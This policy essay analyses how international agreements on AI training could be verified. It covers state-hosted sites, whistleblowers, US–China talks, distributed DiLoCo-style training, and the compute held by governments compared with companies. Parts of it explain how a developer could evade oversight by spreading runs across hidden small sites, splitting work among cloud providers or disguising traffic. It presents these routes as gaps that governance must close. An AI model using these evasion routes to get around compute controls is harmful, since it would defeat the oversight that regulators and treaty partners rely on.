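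*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order," which is fair for now. But instruments that both sides had properly vetted would have an advantage at a state-run site, because they are the only remedy that would work equally well whether or not the host was honest. Managed access depends on what the host chooses to cover.

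### Inspecting the building before the secrets arrive

One IAEA method would suit a new state-run site particularly well. Countries under full safeguards give the agency design information about a new nuclear facility long before it operates, and inspectors compare the building with the plans during construction and afterward. They use this to identify where nuclear material could leave the process unnoticed.

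Before the chips arrive at a training site, inspectors could walk through the empty halls and look for a second fiber route, an undeclared basement or a power line that bypasses the meter. They could also record the capacity of the transformers, which limits how many chips the building can run. The host would have much less to hide then, because the site would not yet hold any weights, training data or code. This is when T, in the earlier inequality, is highest. Inspectors could return whenever the operator empties a hall to install new chips, which may be every few years.

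A state host could accommodate these checks better than most private ones. It would probably be building from scratch and could agree to the checks before construction began, whereas large private campuses are already full of working servers. But any company planning a new campus could do the same if its government required it. The checks also carry a risk for the host, because people who enter a building before the walls are closed can hide devices in them. In the 1980s, the United States discovered that Soviet builders had planted listening devices throughout its new embassy in Moscow. Hosts would want to escort every inspector and scan the walls afterward.

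Good drawings of the site make later evidence more reliable, mainly by showing inspectors that their meters and taps cover every route into and out of the building. The drawings do not show what a chip is computing, and they go out of date when someone adds a cable.

### A site in a third country

If neither side will trust a data center on the other's soil, they could use one in a neutral country. Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral version of their mutually verified data center. It could be small if it only checked samples of training done elsewhere. The example run takes 216 million chip-hours, so rerunning a thousandth of it would take 216,000 chip-hours, or a month on 300 H100s.

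This may not be the easiest of the remedies, despite its small scale, because the host would have to send saved copies of its most valuable model to a foreign country. Both governments would presumably post guards, and the machines would have no outside connection. But a host that had built a national facility mainly to prevent theft of the weights might still not agree to let copies leave the country. It could instead bring the trusted cluster to its own site and let foreign guards watch it there, but that would bring back the original problem of having inspectors inside a secure facility.

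Training frontier models in third countries seems much less likely, and American policy is moving against it. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16, 2026, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies could rent. A government that objects to Chinese companies renting such chips abroad would probably object to sharing a 100,000-chip site with the Chinese state.

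A jointly run site would be easy to verify if the partners could agree to build it. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because partners inside a joint institution normally see enough to know whether anyone is misusing it. They mention the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four other countries put industries essential to war under common control. But as with Belfield's partnership, the partners would know only what happened at the joint site.

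### Would state employees report a violation?

A cheating government could use good engineering to defeat a meter, but it would still need people to carry out the training run. Whether any of them would report it depends on how many know about it and how loyal they are to the government, both of which change when the state staffs the site.

The size of the workforce matters less than how many people know that a run breaks the rules. A government can divide a project so that the engineers who maintain the servers never see the treaty declaration, and the officials who sign it never see the job logs. It can also choose people for their loyalty, monitor them and prosecute them. If 1,000 people know about a violation and each has an independent 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is:

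1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If secrecy cuts the number of people who know to 100 and vetting halves each person's chance of reporting, the chance that anyone reports falls below 10%. These numbers are guesses, and people don't decide independently, since one arrest may silence a whole department. But the calculation shows why a modest change in staffing could have a large effect.

A treaty would need to require each country to legalize employees' reports of violations to foreign inspectors. An employee who tells the American government that an American company is breaking American rules may be a protected whistleblower, but one who tells Chinese inspectors about a classified American run is likely to face an espionage charge. A Chinese employee who did the equivalent would probably fare worse. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public reporting programs, so that staff could report a treaty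 violation without revealing everything else they know.

Interviews have the same weakness, because a person may not speak freely with the state listening. In 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists outside Iraq and to take their families along. The invasion began before the inspectors had interviewed anyone abroad. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to grant that right for the staff of its main AI project, and it seems even less likely that many of the staff would accept.

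State secrets can still leak. Edward Snowden had a security clearance in 2013 when he gave journalists a huge number of documents about American surveillance. But he was one of a great many people with clearances, and he revealed the programs years after they had begun. Inspectors watching a 90-day training run need someone to speak up within weeks.

Employees of private AI companies have been much more willing to disagree publicly with their employers' direction. In July 2026, over 1,300 of them signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Automated development here means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. The letter shows that many people who work on frontier models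 care about this issue, and a government that took over the work would need some of the same people. But signing an open letter with so many colleagues is legal and fairly safe, so it doesn't show that any of them would expose a secret training run.

If the state owns the site and companies are its tenants, most potential whistleblowers work outside the government. The tenants' engineers would know what they were training and could leave for another employer, although they might have signed secrecy agreements to enter the building. A single national project would employ or control nearly everyone who knew enough to object. This is a considerable argument for the tenant model if a treaty is going to depend on whistleblowers.

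### Where American and Chinese talks stand

IFP found support for the claim in the employees' letter that companies are moving quickly toward automating AI research, but was less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. IFP's version of "pacing" would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and, once a project passed one, steer chips and staff toward serving customers or making AI safer. Foreign inspectors would find this harder to verify than a limit on FLOP, because they would have to know what research the chips were used for as well as how much computation they performed.

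One of IFP's 23 recommendations is that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. IFP wants this ready as an option, and chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the risks prove small. It also recommends building a fully verifiable data center, developing ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help, and testing better protection for model weights in a government facility.

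Housing those last tests and the verifiable data center in one building would be useful, because nobody has shown that a site can both keep out a foreign intelligence service and satisfy foreign inspectors. A small cluster with no secrets on it would be an inexpensive place to test this, with one team playing the inspectors and another the spies. The same test would be much harder to run after a government had filled a national facility with classified work.

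The dialogue that IFP hopes to use is new. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced talks on AI but the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Both governments confirmed the talks in September, when Xi visited Washington, and said they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them the AI Dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

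Describing the agenda on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, according to the same article, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

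Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters story mentions inspections, chip registers or advance notice of training runs, and neither reports whether the dialogue's November exchange had taken place. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work.

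So far, the two governments have promised to talk and to warn each other, but they have announced no right for either side to check what the other tells it. The exchange of testing methods is probably the most useful part for verification, since inspectors can't test a model for dangerous abilities until both governments accept the test. The incident channel could grow into something like Daley's example treaty, which would require warning of large training runs without limiting them. He thinks such a treaty would be easier to agree on than a cap, but warns that a country that expects its lead to last has little reason to accept it. Bessent said in November that keeping the American technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in chips.

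*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, looks to past cooperation between the two countries for lessons about verifying AI agreements. The team, which includes Chinese and Western scholars, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can work together. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the agenda.

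## Training spread across many sites

Foreign inspectors, like most of the overseers in earlier sections, would watch a training run at one site. The 100,000 chips of the example run share a campus, a power supply and the same entrances. But engineers have spent several years developing ways to train a single model at sites far apart. How much these methods weaken the case for state hosting depends on what a developer loses by spreading out a run, and on whether the developer tells anyone where the sites are.

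### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary large training runs, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. At every step, each group processes its own share of the batch and calculates a correction to the weights. The groups then exchange their corrections and all apply the average, which keeps the copies identical even though each group trains on different text.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, showed that the copies can drift for quite a long time without much harm. In DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, each group takes several hundred steps alone, then sends only the difference between its new weights and the ones it started from. The groups average these differences and treat the result as one large correction, which also carries over some of the direction of earlier corrections. Every group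 then starts again from the same updated weights.

The amount of data each site has to send is:

Data sent = (number of steps ÷ steps between exchanges) × size of one copy

Take a run of 100,000 steps with a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, whose weights fill 810 gigabytes. Exchanging at every step and exchanging every 500 steps give:

100,000 × 810 GB = 81,000,000 GB

(100,000 ÷ 500) × 810 GB = 162,000 GB

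In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues estimate that one step for such a model takes 26 seconds. At that pace, the average data rate falls from about 250 gigabits per second to half a gigabit, which a good business internet connection can carry.

In practice, the link must be faster than that, because the chips may sit idle during each exchange. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required links of 324 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 34 gigabits per second with an exchange every 100 steps. The required speed fell only about tenfold even though the amount of data sent fell a hundredfold. Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the waiting by sending the model in pieces while the chips keep working.

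### What rare exchanges cost

The original DiLoCo test used eight groups and a model with 150 million weights. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training that used the same time and compute. Ordinary training reached 14.72 when it split that compute into eight times as many smaller steps, but this took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. These losses are small, but the largest model in the study had 400 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3 model.

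Increasing the number of groups from eight to 64 used eight times the compute but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Charles and colleagues tested larger models and compared the prediction error with that of ordinary training on the same amount of text. With 2.4 billion weights and an exchange every 30 steps, the error was 0.1% lower for two groups, 0.3% higher for four, and 1.1% higher for eight. The increase for eight groups was 3.9% in a model with 35 million weights, so it shrinks as models grow. At 10 billion weights, the largest size in the study, they tested at most four groups, and the error with four was again 0.3% higher.

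A 1% penalty is more expensive than it sounds, because a lot of extra compute reduces the error only slightly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) converts the results into compute and finds that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of it, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same model. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, the factor for n groups is:

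Extra compute = 1.5^(log₈ n)

Extrapolating to 10,000 groups gives about six. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes far beyond the data. It may be too pessimistic for large models, because the penalty shrinks as models grow, but nobody has trained a frontier model this way to find out.

In Google's most recent version, the groups no longer have to wait for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program called the syncer collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, combines them and sends the result back. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training on standard tests for models of up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, chips using the method did useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed chips and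 continue. Large developers therefore have a reason to adopt the method even if their chips are all in one place.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. In Google's benchmark comparison, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

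### How far internet training is from the frontier

The largest completed training run over ordinary internet connections, measured by compute, appears to be the one described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). It trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anyone with at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, could join without approval, and a blockchain system rewarded participants whose updates improved the model. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with no more than 20 contributing at a time.

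The participants in Covenant's training exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which together cut the data exchanged by a factor of over 4,000. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens. This is an achievement, although Llama 2 was nearly three years old by then. A chat version of Covenant did better than K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size, on hard mathematics problems but considerably worse on school-level ones.

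Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to calculate the corrections. For Covenant that gives:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a later run with a bigger model but far less compute. Macrocosmos, the developer, trained 100 billion weights on only 1.1 billion tokens over two days, then stopped because of the cost. The run was a test of the system and did not produce a finished model. Each of its 48 participants had one chip and held only part of the model, whereas each Covenant participant held all of it. The chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have side by side, not counting the pauses to synchronize weights.

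| Run | Weights | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Grok 4's compute is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 9-billion-weight test | 9 billion | 141 billion | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 66,000 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |

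Grok 4 is a 2025 model, so the gap to the current frontier is probably wider. Axios reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site to train GPT-6 Astra. Covenant's 20 contributors used 160 in total.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that it would do so this decade. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, a late-2024 run by the startup Prime Intellect, and came about 15 months after it. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the gap is closing.

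Finding enough chips may be harder than connecting them. Epoch AI's example of pooled volunteer compute is Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers and at its peak was fast enough to do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is twenty times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty bans training, but a fiftieth of the 10²⁷ FLOP cap in some other proposals. It also overstates what the volunteers could contribute to training a large model, because many of their machines would be poorly suited to it. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI calculates that the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, someone would have to pay for those chips without the bitcoin that owners of Bitcoin equipment earn in return.

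### Who runs the network and who knows about it

People often use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably for training spread across many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose distinguishing the terms by who is in charge. In distributed training, one organization coordinates pools of chips that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community supplies the chips and no central body coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, although they note that no project was yet fully decentralized.

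The Covenant run still depended on a central point. Participants put their updates in storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator program chose which ones to use. A court order to Cloudflare would probably have interrupted the run. Kryś and colleagues worry about a future network that nobody could order to stop because it has no such central point. Its computers would find each other, check each other's work and replace members that drop out.

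The distinction between distributed and decentralized training helps a regulator work out whom to hold responsible. For state hosting, the bigger question is whether the regulator knows where the chips are, and the distinction doesn't settle that. A company that declares twenty linked data centers and a government that hides twenty are both doing distributed training. Covenant was closer to decentralized training, but it was public from the start because a project has to advertise to get strangers to contribute chips.

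### A declared network of large sites

Large companies spread out their training runs mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt network of 23 sites with about 3.7 million chips. The network could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4's, in about 100 days. The average site would draw about 435 megawatts and hold 160,000 chips, more than the whole example run uses. Each site would draw far more than the roughly 10 megawatts below which satellites begin to miss data centers.

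Companies with good fiber links between sites may not need DiLoCo. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 chips, a small number by frontier standards, split between two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart. Training ran at over 96% of the speed Nvidia had measured at a single site.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, don't expect this kind of network to escape governments' notice. In Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, however many sites they use. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and laying large fiber cables between sites requires construction that is hard to hide. In the same article, Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft's deals with fiber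 companies exceed $10 billion. Heim and Pilz are probably right about sites this large. Overseeing a declared network is still more complicated than overseeing one campus, and the complications differ for each of the four functions that state hosting is supposed to serve.

Declaring the run works much as before, but the developer has to list every site, and the threshold has to apply to the run's total compute. California's threshold already does, because it counts the FLOP that went into a model. A limit on the speed of a single cluster would not measure that total.

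Monitoring also remains possible, but the overseer has to add up the results from all the sites. A state that hosted one average site in the 23-site network would see about 4% of the computation and could not tell from its own meters how large the whole run was. In Google's method, each group regularly reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. An overseer who could read those reports could estimate the run's total FLOP and compare it with the power meters at all the sites. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which a register of AI chips would leave out, so the developer should have to declare the syncer's location too.

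Training spread across many sites is harder to audit because inspectors who rerun part of it need to know which updates reached a site and in what order. When groups don't wait for each other, the order depends on small differences in timing. Google's engineers record these events to replay a run exactly, and an overseer could require the same log. Inspectors might then find it convenient to rerun the work one group does between two exchanges, since it needs data from only one site. The zero-knowledge scheme from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not yet cover training at several sites.

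Spreading training across many sites affects pausing the most. In an ordinary run, cutting the power to one hall stalls the others. Google designed its new method to prevent this, so if a government shuts down one of eight equal sites, the other seven continue. Switching off the syncer would not stop the chips immediately, since each group could continue alone from its own copy. A government can therefore pause the run reliably only if it controls every site or can give orders to the company that does. Every site also holds a full copy of the model, so a run across 23 sites could give someone 23 places to steal the weights or restart the training.

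Forethought's plan for an international project would put half the computing capacity in the United States and half in other member countries. Low-communication training makes it more realistic for the members to share one training run, and any of them could withdraw its own chips. But if each country's site holds a complete copy of the weights, the project loses the protection of dividing them among its members. Orion's approach, in which each participant holds only part of the weights, would fit the plan better, but nobody has shown that it works near frontier scale.

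Reinforcement learning could also add to the list of sites. Servers that generate a model's answers for training can work with weights that are a few steps out of date, so they don't need fast links. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, though the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from in tests that Kryś and colleagues cite. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. A declaration that listed only the sites where weights change would therefore have left out four-fifths of the project's compute.

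### Many small unregistered sites

A developer that spreads a run across small sites and reports none of them is harder to oversee. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent methods could let developers train at frontier scale on scattered hardware, and that those who want to avoid regulation may arrange their chips to escape registration and monitoring.

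None of the four functions of hosting works directly in this case. The developer has declared nothing, so the state has no run to monitor, no records to audit and no power supply to cut. Custody of the official training site doesn't help, because the run isn't there. The authorities first have to find the chips, and they can pause training at each site only once they have found it.

Spreading training across sites matters most for treaties with fairly high limits. Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP takes so many chips that satellites could usually find them if they were all at one site. The few dozen chips needed to break the MIRI draft's limit fit in one room, so a violator would have little reason to spread them out.

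*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more radical objection from a researcher named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. The paper takes this objection seriously and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Mueller's argument seems too strong for current frontier training. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that training a frontier model across a network of them is almost impossible. Kryś and colleagues also point out that low-communication methods change where the chips can be but don't reduce the number a developer needs, and if anything increase it.

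A hidden network also gives investigators more chances. Suppose they have a 2% chance per year of finding any particular site, and there are 50 sites. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The chances of detecting each site may not be independent, since a method that misses one well-disguised site may miss them all. But finding one site could be very useful, because a site training with DiLoCo would hold a full copy of the model and probably some record of where it had been sending updates.

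### Countermeasures

Rahman recommends tracking chips, setting limits on the memory as well as the compute of unregistered clusters, examining financial records, and encouraging whistleblowers. These measures depend less on building size than satellite searches do.

Tracking chips is the most important measure because it works the same way however the owner arranges them. Epoch AI estimates that training across 10,000 groups would take six times as much compute, so a developer would need the equivalent of 600,000 H100s to match the example run in 90 days. That is more than half of the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators might fail to trace. Those untraced chips presumably belong to many unrelated owners, and assembling most of them secretly would be very difficult. However, their estimate is less reassuring if the chips can be used together without being in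 one place. The register would also have to cover small sites, because one limited to large data centers would miss the sites that a distributed run could use.

Limiting memory could help because a site using DiLoCo has to hold the whole model, plus the working data that training requires. Cruz notes that the participant with the least memory therefore determines how large the model can be, which is why everyone who joined Covenant needed eight expensive chips. A memory limit could cover a site that is slow but able to hold a large model. Authorities could also check it fairly easily, since the amount of memory on each type of chip is public. But running a large model also takes a lot of memory, so a strict limit would require many hospitals, universities and businesses to register. It would also be less effective against methods that divide the model, if those improve.

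Limits on the links between chips look less promising. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Al Ramiah and colleagues, who doubt them because large runs now need about a hundredth of the bandwidth they once did. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's traffic monitor detected DiLoCo, but only between two servers they controlled.

Financial investigators may have more success, because one organization still pays for the chips, electricity and rent at the many small sites. Banking law offers a precedent. American law makes it a crime, called structuring, to split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a bank's reporting threshold, even if the money was obtained legally. A compute law could likewise make it a crime to divide a training run to stay below a threshold, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

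A developer might also divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only an ordinary customer. Kryś and colleagues think that investigators could detect this from how much data the rented chips exchange and with which addresses, but that a developer could probably disguise some of the traffic. Detection would require the cloud companies to share information with each other, and Heim and Pilz also favor a government program for such sharing. Kryś and colleagues consider progress on customer checks too slow for the risk.

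The effect of whistleblowers is harder to assess. Fifty sites need more landlords, electricians and technicians than one does, but most of these people would have no idea what the chips were doing. A rule against unregistered chips helps, because a technician can recognize a rack of H100s without knowing what they are training. Rewards would help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. If a government confiscated a hidden site with 100 H100s, worth about $3.1 million at 2025 prices, a 10% reward would be over $300,000, several years' pay for many technicians. Rewards could work quite well against a company, but if the hidden network belonged to the technician's own government, a foreign government would have to pay, and collecting the reward could be treason.

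## How much frontier compute a state host could hold

A state host can count chips, read meters and stop runs only at the sites it controls, and governments control very little of the world's AI compute. They could build more, take over some of what companies have, or leave the chips in private hands and send monitors.

### The largest public and private systems

The most powerful US government computer for AI is probably El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses mainly for nuclear weapons research. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. In February 2025 the largest private site had 200,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so El Capitan had 22% as much compute. It has 3% as much as today's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

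Newer government machines belong to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for using AI in science. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that the first of them, Lux, was running by November 2026. Two more, Equinox and Solstice, are planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* lists 10,000 Grace Blackwell chips for Equinox and 100,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips for Solstice. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* originally listed Blackwell chips for both.

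That change matters a lot. A hundred thousand H100s would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count of the world's chips, but Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and Rubin chips are faster still. Nvidia's Ian Buck puts Solstice at 5,000 exaflops, or 5 × 10²¹ operations per second. This appears to be the speed for 4-bit numbers, and Rubin chips are only about a third as fast with the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI uses for its comparisons. On that basis, Solstice would have:

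(5 × 10²¹ ÷ 3) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 840,000 H100-equivalents

That is a rough conversion, but it makes Solstice a serious machine, with about 4% of the world total. (Buck also says it will be five times as powerful as the whole TOP500 list of supercomputers. That list ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower, so the comparison flatters Solstice.)

| System | Owner or host | Status | H100-equivalents |
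|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | Running | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Running | 1,019,000 |
| Solstice, Illinois | Argonne National Laboratory | Planned | About 840,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Running | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Running | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Running | 769,000 |
| El Capitan, California | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Running | About 44,000 |
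| Equinox, Illinois | Argonne National Laboratory | Being installed in 2026 | About 25,000 |

The private figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Equinox would need 360 days for the example run, well past Epoch AI's nine-month limit for an economical run. Solstice could finish it in about 11 days.

By the time Solstice opens, though, it may be small compared with the largest private sites. The record for the largest private site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest will have over 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November, and a newer Epoch AI table puts it at 1,246. SpaceX may have switched on new halls, or Epoch AI may have corrected an estimate. Either way, the extra 300 megawatts would power about eight times as much compute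 as El Capitan has.

A single large site also holds only part of a big company's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and six times what Solstice would have.

### What each side is spending

In July, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The Energy Department announced the mission's first 278 funded projects at the same event, so a large share of the money may go to research rather than chips.

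Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, or about $5 billion every two and a half days, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

The companies have also promised much more. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of future commitments by these four and Oracle. The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so not all of the $3 trillion will go to chips. Even if only a tenth went to AI hardware, that would be 60 times the Genesis commitments.

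*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had already found that companies' AI supercomputers were outpacing those of governments and universities.

### Building state capacity

How much compute a government would have to build depends on what it wants to host. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for the five leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use in December 2025, or 30% of the world total. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, which includes training. If the other four did the same, the five used about 3 million H100-equivalents for research and development.

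Three million H100s would cost about $94 billion at the 2025 price of $31,250 each, not counting buildings and networks. Newer chips should be cheaper for the same speed. The site would need about 2.5 gigawatts if it had the same ratio of compute to power as Colossus 2, which is twice what Colossus 2 can draw. A rich country could afford this, since the US defense budget is around ten times the cost of the chips.

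Construction time is the harder constraint. Epoch AI found that buildings at a large Huawei site in China took about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, and that a similar building elsewhere took about 550 days. If the private record for compute keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow sixfold in 550 days and almost elevenfold in two years. A government site planned to match today's leader would open with 9% to 17% of the compute the leader has by then.

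The government can recover some of that by choosing its chips late. By the conversion above, switching Solstice to Rubin chips more than tripled its planned compute without adding any chips. But the government would be competing for those chips with companies that buy far more of them, and unless it got priority, it might not get enough even if it had the money.

### Taking control of private capacity

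Using chips that are already installed would be faster, and it would be easy in one respect because OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all of their hardware. Together they account for almost half of the five developers' compute. The government could take over a lease on part of Stargate Abilene, install its own guards and scheduling software, and sublet the chips to OpenAI.

The rent would be manageable too. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion for a fleet that averaged around a million H100-equivalents, or about $16,000 per H100-equivalent per year. At that rate, the example run would cost about $390 million. The developer would have paid rent anyway, so the state's net cost might be little more than security, software and any premium Oracle charged.

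Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly use chips that they or their parent companies own, so the government would often have no lease to take over. The companies would have to agree to rent their data halls to the government and then train in them under its rules. They have little apparent reason to do so without an incentive or a legal threat.

The obvious legal threat is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests could give a government project a monopoly on frontier compute. The Act lets the president control distribution and make companies put defense contracts ahead of their other orders. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the most resistance if the president acts without the approval of Congress or the courts.

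There are good reasons to doubt that the act could be used to move every commercial training run to a state site so that officials can supervise it. To control distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Giving a military training run priority fits these conditions fairly well, but supervising commercial runs doesn't, because the shortage would be of oversight rather than chips. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

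A priority contract also does not transfer ownership. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months because Congress had not authorized the seizure. A president who took over Colossus 2 by executive order would face the same objection. A seizure would be much easier to defend in court if Congress passed a new statute authorizing it and the government compensated the owners, but it would no longer be quick.

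### Putting monitors in private data centers

Monitoring leaves the chips where they are, as the MIRI draft treaty would. Epoch AI's list of large AI data centers has 99 sites. Suppose a government stationed 20 people at each, at $250,000 a year per person including overheads:

99 × 20 × $250,000 ≈ $495 million a year

Sensors and secure computers would add to this cost, and the number of staff is a guess. But even ten times this cost would be less than 1% of what the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026.

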